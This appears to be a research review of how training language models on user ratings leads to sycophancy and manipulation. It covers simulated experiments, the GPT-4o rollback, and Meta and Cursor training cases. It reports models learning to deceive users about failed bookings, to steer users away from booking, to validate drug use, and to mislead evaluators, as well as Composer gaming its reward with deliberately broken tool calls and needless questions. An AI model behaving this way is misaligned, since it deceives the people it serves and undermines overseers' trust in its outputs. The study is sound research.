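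The veto stopped the booking assistant from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking. The judging model often failed to recognise this as a problem, even though it could see the failed search and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. In one conversation, a user planning a trip to Bali mentions being nervous about the monkeys at the temples, and the flight search fails. After training with the veto, the model planned to mention the monkeys and encourage the user to consider other dates or destinations. The user is unlikely to learn that the search failed, so this may be harder to discover than a false claim that the booking had succeeded.

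In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. Filtering doesn't change what the simulated users like, so presumably they still gave the more encouraging replies better ratings, and training kept reinforcing those replies.

### Benchmarks and written reasoning

Williams and colleagues next checked whether existing tests would have revealed the harmful behaviour to a developer. They used two sycophancy tests. One measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and the other measures whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. A toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences and measures how offensive the results are. Training on user feedback often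 left all these scores nearly unchanged, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. Models also trained on safety data sometimes scored better than the original, although they were still harmful in the therapy setting.

The harmful behaviour carried over to topics the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to other settings. A model that had learned to play down risks when giving advice also lied consistently about bookings. Checking conversations like those used in training works better when the harm is blatant, but outside evaluators usually can't access such conversations.

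The researchers also took a model trained in the therapy setting, where 10% of users were gameable, and asked it to write out its reasoning before replying. It had not done this during training. They gave it the same user twice, an exhausted restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, and changed only his character traits. When they described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and that the therapist should validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it planned to talk him out of using the drug.

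The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him, yet only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. Williams and colleagues call such justifications motivated reasoning, after people's habit of building a case for a conclusion they already favour. They are cautious about inferring intent from the reasoning, because what a model writes may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. But a developer who checked the reasoning for signs of the problem would mostly have found sincere-sounding concern for the user.

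### How much the simulation can prove

The researchers' instructions made the simulated users reward harm, so it isn't surprising that a model trained to please them became harmful. The study also can't show how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is. Because the model can learn to target 2% of users, their argument holds even if only a small minority give such feedback. They considered repeated training on real users too costly, and possibly unethical given the subject matter.

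That reply is fairly convincing about whether gameable users exist. It is less convincing about the training signal, since a real product would combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other rewards, and its data would be much noisier. The clues about who is gameable would also be weaker than a note in the user's profile. The findings about detection and prevention depend less on realistic users. Even if the simulated users were unrealistic, the tests missed behaviour that was plainly there, and vetoing one form of deception led to another.

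Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training, although the researchers had spent less effort tuning it for them. This suggests that the 8-billion-parameter model was not unusually easy to corrupt. KTO doesn't seem to be essential, because a method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to add much harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about the theoretical risk that models slowly influence users' preferences.

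### A study with human evaluators

Williams and colleagues cited an experiment from the same year as evidence that real people are vulnerable too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with standard RLHF methods and then asked people to judge whether the answers were correct. The judges were paid evaluators rather than users with a stake in the answer, but the tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could compare people's judgments with the correct answers.

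Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a reading comprehension task, in which the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They used two different reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For the second task, programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

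For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, and gave them three minutes per question with the passage at hand. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
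|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. They put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

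The trained reading model was better at inventing evidence, picking quotations that seemed to support its answer, and sticking to one side. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs with fewer separate functions. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

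Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the models trained on ratings learned to mislead because the reward was imperfect, not because of reinforcement learning itself. The researchers then tried to detect the misleading behaviour with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a similar probe had identified deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead.

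### The dispute over the reading task

Two years later, Micah Carroll, a co-author of the study with simulated users, helped challenge this one. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and argued that the training was far from standard. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could not check the argument against the text.

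The model in training wasn't given most of the passage either. The code cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified nearly 90% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer. A model without that information can still learn to argue well for a guess. In their own rerun of the original setup, the trained models picked the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

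They then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model and gave the full passage to both it and the model in training. They used a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, because Llama 2 can't process such long texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and revised the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

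The critique's evidence is less clear-cut than its claim that the missing text explains the entire original result. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the text again, the reward increased while accuracy stayed near chance. They count this as an absence of reward hacking because accuracy didn't fall. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, and a growing reward with flat accuracy fits that pattern. Only human evaluators could settle whether the arguments had become more misleading, and the critics didn't repeat that part of the study. They reran one of the three setups. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in programming, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

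Chandna and colleagues also published a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they hid the passage deliberately to imitate real raters, since people with limited time can't check a long source. They point out that many companies shorten texts to save computing power, and that they never instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. Chandna and colleagues answer that the study's paper doesn't mention the missing passage, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had help, such as a tool for checking quotations. A reader commenting on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another copy of the critique, adds that researchers who cited the study had assumed its setup was natural.

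The critics have the stronger argument about whether this was standard RLHF, but the study still shows what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts. Many users, like the reward model, have only the reply to judge by. But an assistant can often find the right answer, and the corrected run suggests that training may then reward accuracy. It also leaves Williams and colleagues with weaker evidence from real people than they claimed in 2024. Neither side disputes that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and the critics consider the danger greater with users than with annotators.

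### How preference training amplifies agreement

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of task. They also found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in a public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic had collected. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

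*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a formal account of how training magnifies such a preference. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains the mechanism briefly. If the starting model's agreeable answers already tend to earn higher rewards, the reward model learns to treat agreement as a merit, and training produces more of it. The standard mathematics of RLHF makes the size of the effect easy to see. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal result of training on a reward $r$ is

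$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $y$ is a possible answer. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user 40% of the time, and agreement adds 0.5 to an answer's reward but makes no other difference. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, or about 2.7, and the share of agreeing answers rises to 64%. Halving the penalty brings it to 83%. A modest bias in the ratings can therefore become a strong habit in the model, and nobody has to prefer flattery by a wide margin.

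*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that more preference data can't solve this, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the winner was better or just more agreeable. That is convincing if the new raters have the same bias, but raters who know the subject could at least tell the two apart more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* instead changes the training objective to find the model closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, on the condition that it agrees with users no more than the starting model did. In the example, this means reducing every agreeing answer's share by the same factor until together they make up 40% again, while keeping what the model learned about which of them are better.

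Larger models may also be less susceptible to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 17 models in which training on preferences or similar signals increased sycophancy, but greater size and training for reasoning strengthened resistance to it. Williams and colleagues expected the opposite for manipulation, because better training methods should find more effective ways to please the rater. Both could be right, because a capable model may resist a user's wrong answer to a quiz question and still learn subtler ways to earn a good rating. A limit on agreement wouldn't prevent those, or the booking assistant's false confirmations, which didn't involve agreeing with anyone's opinion. The limit could also do harm when the user is right. If the starting model contradicted correct users too often, training could do little to fix this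 without making the model less agreeable elsewhere.

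## What happened in deployed assistants trained on user feedback

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, people posted examples of ChatGPT's absurd praise. Fortune reported that it enthusiastically encouraged one user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". When another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential.

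OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a much fuller explanation on 2 May, it said the updated model had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

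### How harmless changes can add up

The April update to GPT-4o combined many small changes, each of which had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. They affected how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, among other things, and included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

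A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery gains $f$ points from the thumbs reward and loses $c$ points from the primary reward, and the thumbs reward has a share $w$ of the total weight. Flattery then changes the total reward by

$$w f - (1-w)\,c$$

Let $f$ be 2 and $c$ be 1. If the developer gives thumbs a weight of 30%, flattery changes the reward by 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so training still discourages it. Suppose another change, perhaps to the training data, halves the penalty $c$. Without the thumbs reward, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.5. With both changes, flattery raises the reward by 0.25, so training starts to encourage it. Testing either change alone would not have revealed this.

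### The decision to launch

Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, had experts try the model by hand, checked its safety, and ran an A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of real users. The safety checks could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

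The automated tests and the A/B test both looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of the new version, which the company called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the concern never reached the formal review. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI had identified the problem before the launch.

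OpenAI launched the model against the judgment of its testers because the numbers showed that users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

### Why the A/B test approved the update

The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used as a reward in training. A rating mixes true benefit with belief error and mood, and an A/B test compares only the totals. Suppose the old version has a true benefit of 3 and gets 1 point from belief error and mood, while the new version has a true benefit of 2 and gets 3 points from them. The ratings are 4 and 5, so the new version wins the test even though it helps people less. Adding more users would make the measurement more precise but would not remove this bias.

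An A/B test can still reveal when a reward model used in training predicts high ratings for text that real people dislike. Because it doesn't measure help separately, it can't show when people like something that doesn't help them. Return visits are a slightly different signal, but people who enjoy flattery also have a reason to return.

Harm to a small group would barely show in these averages, as in the simulated experiments. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version caused all of them to quit, the share of users who returned would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points.

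Many of the people who noticed the problem were in a better position to judge than the users being flattered. The expert testers compared the model's behaviour with the company's guidelines, and readers of the screenshots saw flattery meant for somebody else. Some recipients noticed too, including the writer Tim Urban, who joked that feedback on his manuscript had made him feel like Mark Twain. The praise was so exaggerated that many users recognised it as flattery, but a milder version with equally good A/B results might have stayed in use for much longer.

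### How much the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams at the company traced the shift to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account compares two versions of the model that differ only in whether training used the thumbs reward, a comparison that would settle the matter.

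Some evidence also suggests that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were not the only cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the version from late March that OpenAI restored. If OpenAI first used the ratings as a reward in April, they can't have caused the sycophancy in GG.

It is uncertain whether April was the first time OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The programmer Simon Willison, writing on his blog about OpenAI's second post, was surprised that it appeared to be, since the company had been collecting these ratings for a couple of years. But in its first post, OpenAI said it already used user signals such as thumbs to teach its models to apply its principles, so the ratings may have influenced earlier versions in some other way. OpenAI had also seen memory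 make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

The case also provides little evidence about lasting harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Their investigation describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, but HH, the April update, was in general use for only a few days and can't account for most of that period. The cases don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

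### Hearts and code edits

Meta and Cursor have described what happened when they trained on reactions from real users.

| Product | Feedback in the reward | Reported gain | Unwanted behaviour | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (April 2025) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Favourable A/B test | Flattery and validation | Return to the March version |
| Meta AI (2025) | Predicted hearts | Hearts up 9.7% or 28%, depending on weight | Needless farewells | Lower weight on hearts |
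| Cursor's completion tool (2025) | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Acceptance rate up 28% | None reported | None needed |
| Cursor's Composer (2026) | Users' responses to its work | Edits kept up 2.28%, annoyed follow-ups down 3.13% | Broken tool calls, needless questions | Corrected rewards |

Meta's test is better evidence of cause and effect than the GPT-4o case, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The gain from the heavier weight is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%, while the interval for the lighter weight is about 1% to 19%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may have little besides their feelings to judge a reply by.

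The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated. Some of the fall may have come from training less on helpfulness rather than from a problem with hearts. The training had a fixed budget, and the heavier weight on hearts reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to about 54%. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% with either weight on hearts.

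The farewells are easier to explain. Meta used a separate set of prompts for each reward model, so on the prompts for hearts, a pointless goodbye apparently wasn't penalized for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues limited the problem by lowering the weight, but said that a complete solution was still an open question. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. That should stop a model from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello, as one of Meta's versions did, but it wouldn't stop flattery that annotators also mistake for help.

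They also propose using predicted hearts to block new models that users would like less, alongside checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety. These checks are essential because a heart score alone would have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test and would probably favour a more flattering model.

Jackson and colleagues describe two tricks that Composer learned from live feedback. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. One trick was to make an invalid call on purpose when Composer was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a negative reward.

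Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a discarded example scores 0. If the chance of success is 30%, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken call, which gets the example discarded, scores better. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures. In this example they now score −1, so an honest attempt never has a lower expected reward.

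Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer always gained by asking more of them. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward. The simulated booking assistant learned a similar trick after failed searches.

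Cursor's completion tool also received zero reward when it showed no suggestion. That incentive was harmful in a tool that people ask to do a job, but it was useful in one that only completes code, because the developers wanted it to withhold some suggestions. Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of coding, and dismissed far fewer.

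Both of Composer's tricks avoided a bad score without changing what the user believed about the work, so they are feedback gaming but not persuasion in the sense used here. The GPT-4o update and Meta's more cheerful replies are closer to persuasion, though neither developer reported anything like the false booking confirmations in the simulated experiments. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that real products don't learn to deceive people, because the faults that developers found were easy to see or count, such as repeated goodbyes or a fall in edits. Han and colleagues found the change in tone with a simple classifier and by reading examples, and they admit that this approach could miss subtler changes.

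### What developers now promise

In its first post about the update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. These promises address what went wrong in the April decision, because testers' doubts could now outweigh good ratings.

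Three months later, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback, but gave no details. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they returned each day, week or month, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. Usefulness is one reason people return, but HH had also brought users back more often.

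The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, commits the company to optimising responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The commitment is welcome, but someone has to decide which time is beneficial. If OpenAI decides by looking at ratings or return visits, it will be relying on the same measures it used to approve the April update.

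The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but written rules didn't prevent that update either. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published specifications, cites the update as an example of behaviour that didn't match the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the Model Spec. It usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of current models, and says training can accidentally teach behaviour that breaks the rules.

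OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want people to use ChatGPT more. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says that usage becomes deeper and more persistent as AI turns from a novelty into a habit, and that this predictability strengthens the company's finances. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo shows that usage remained a company goal after the public statements about engagement, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained a model to increase usage. Daily use could also grow because the product became more useful.

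The published measurements give more reason for optimism about the models' behaviour than about the use of feedback. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let users choose a personality, including a "friendly" one.

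In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests designed to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI concludes from the results that its models have improved broadly over time, though a small part of the difference comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests measure how a finished model behaves, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from changing how OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To find that out, OpenAI would have to compare models that differ only in the weight given to user feedback, as Meta did with hearts.

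## How well ratings track the help people actually received

OpenAI and Meta measured how much users liked their models' answers, but not how much the answers helped those users. To compare the two, researchers need a task whose result they can measure separately from the users' approval.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 150 maths and 150 trivia questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan. Participants saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately, or marked a tie. They then received one of the two at random, one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search and a three-minute limit. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

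The majority preferred the more helpful plan on 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, counting a tied vote as half. Choosing at random would give 50%. On 129 of the 300 questions, the majority preferred the less helpful plan.

### Scoring a plan's helpfulness

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer after the first. A plan might therefore look good only because stronger players happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. Here an item is a question combined with a plan. The chance that person $j$ answers item $i$ correctly on the first try is

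$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty, $\gamma_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong players from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before. With $\gamma = 1$, someone with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1. The difficulty score also has to account for how long people took when they got the answer right. Both plans belong to the same question, so the one with the lower difficulty helped more. Simpler scores based on accuracy or time alone gave the same overall result.

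People randomly assigned the plan they had chosen were about as fast and accurate as people assigned the one they had rejected. This suggests that knowing what suits them personally doesn't explain why people disagree with the average.

### How far near-ties could explain the result

It is unfair to blame people for choosing the worse of two plans that are almost equally good. The data may also be wrong about which plan is better, since only about nine people carried out each maths plan and eight each trivia plan.

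Suppose one plan has a true success rate of 90% and the other 80%. With nine people on each, the plan that does better in the data is the truly better one only about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. A perfect judge of plans would then seem to be right only 72% of the time. If people pick the truly better plan with probability $a$, and the data identify it with probability $r$, the agreement a researcher observes is

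$$a r + (1-a)(1-r)$$

With $r = 0.72$, the observed figures correspond to a true rate of about 55% in maths and 63% in trivia. If the plans typically differed by only four points, $r$ would be about 0.6 and the true rate in trivia could be almost 80%, but a wrong choice would then make very little difference. The real scores also use speed, so they are probably more reliable than this calculation assumes. With 150 questions in each subject, the observed percentages have a margin of error of about eight points.

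Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair had clearly better results than the worse one. This is weak evidence that the plans differed much in how helpful they were, because they used those same results to decide which plan was better. If two plans both had a true success rate of 85% and nine people tried each, one would lead by chance by about 13 percentage points on average.

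Other evidence shows that the scores aren't pure noise. Balepur and colleagues also had an AI agent carry out the plans, and in 62.7% of trivia questions, the plan that worked better for the agent also helped people more. Some pairs of plans also had very different scores. In a question about a basketball player's scoring, most people chose a plan that used totals over all her games. Its success rate was 30%, compared with 100% for the plan that calculated her points per game.

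So near-ties probably explain part of the low agreement, though this is more plausible for trivia than for maths. People could usually recognise a very bad plan. The researchers included checks in which one plan was plainly wrong, and they excluded only seven people for failing these or the other attention checks. But they had reviewed the real plans by hand, so participants mostly had to rank two reasonable ones. People who rate answers for training often face a similar choice, because they compare several answers from one model.

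Weak agreement between ratings and helpfulness can remove most of the benefit of choosing the best-rated of a hundred answers, as in the earlier example. If helpfulness and ratings are jointly normal, 55% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, so choosing by rating captures about 16% of the improvement that choosing by helpfulness would bring. At 63% agreement, it captures about 40%.

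### What makes an answer appealing

People preferred shorter plans. In trivia they also liked plans that reused words from the question, and in maths they liked plans with repetitive wording, perhaps because these looked well organised. A few such features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in preferences, but none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and only about 5% in trivia. Shorter plans did help somewhat in trivia, though.

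Some flaws showed up only when people used a plan. One question asked about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works. Most people preferred the plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his major films. Five people then searched for that phrase and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a flop. In other cases the plan was correct but hard to follow. When Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent, they found that most errors came from carrying out a correct step badly.

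Reward models can learn these tastes. In trivia, six widely used reward models matched people's preferences on 60% to 66% of questions, but matched what helped people on only 51% to 53%. There was no consistent gap in maths.

The earlier finding that people prefer answers matching the user's views comes from ordinary conversations with an assistant. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, empathetic or assertive. A statistical model using only these labels predicted the preferred answer 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points.

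Human raters in the study were more likely to prefer an answer if it was truthful, and also if it agreed with the user. Their ratings are therefore misleading mainly when a truthful answer has to disagree with the user. The study used GPT-4 to judge which answers were truthful, so it is better evidence of what people prefer than of how often those preferences led them to choose false answers.

### Advice about people's own conflicts

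Personal advice has no answer key, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues used other people's judgments as the standard in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They tested 11 models: four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human respondents did.

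Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models responded with endorsement 47% of the time on average.

For the advice requests and harmful statements, these rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the action. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the harmful statements, so endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies to them. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since replaced, so current rates may differ.

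The experiments on people matter more here. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. One also varied how human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that either took their side or didn't. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing version on scales from 1 to 7.

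| Effect of endorsement | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to replies that endorsed their behaviour, even though those replies made them less willing to apologise or change it. They also trusted the endorsing models more, and many described them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce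 its influence on them.

The design has no neutral condition, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The cause of the difference matters for psychology but less for training, which would favour the endorsing reply over the critical one in either case.

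A more serious limitation is that Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the conversations actually helped people. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The imagined disputes have a clearer standard, although it comes from Reddit voters. The study also recorded people's intentions just after the conversation rather than their later behaviour, and all the participants lived in the United States. Even so, its results closely fit the earlier argument, because endorsement raised the rating while making users surer of a view that, at least in the imagined disputes, most outsiders thought was wrong.

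### Thumbs on conversations that could do harm

The same pattern appears in ratings that people gave during ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, analysed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users of its assistant, Claude, had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The study looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over decisions and actions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

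Another Claude model classified the conversations. In a validation set, more than 95% of its severity labels were within one level of a human's. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation, for all three kinds and across subject areas.

The study also looked for signs that users had already been harmed. Some had come to believe a conspiracy theory the assistant had endorsed, or had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting someone. Their conversations still received more thumbs-up than average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, most such users continued to believe what the assistant had told them.

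Ratings were far below average when users had sent a message that the assistant wrote, or followed its moral judgment, and the conversation showed signs that this had gone against their values. One user said of such a message that "it wasn't me". The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier found these cases by looking for signs such as regret, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down. But they show that a rating can record harm once the user has noticed it, though most of the users who had adopted false beliefs hadn't noticed.

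These are correlations. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative replies to the same messages, so they can't tell whether a more careful answer would have been rated lower. People who seek emotional support may also rate more generously. Severe potential to distort users' view of reality appeared in only 0.076% of the larger sample, though for a popular assistant that is still many people.

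A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers seemed less biased than users' thumbs ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones this model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. Combining user ratings with other standards may therefore dilute their bias, although in this test it did not make the reward discourage disempowering replies.

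### What users' complaints reveal

Users often notice a mistake that a model would miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how useful users' reactions are. They collected 1,000 real cases in which a user corrected an assistant, complained, rephrased a request or asked for clarification. They left out praise and complaints that reflected only one person's taste, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. They had a large model and a small one revise the original answers, with and without the user's comment.

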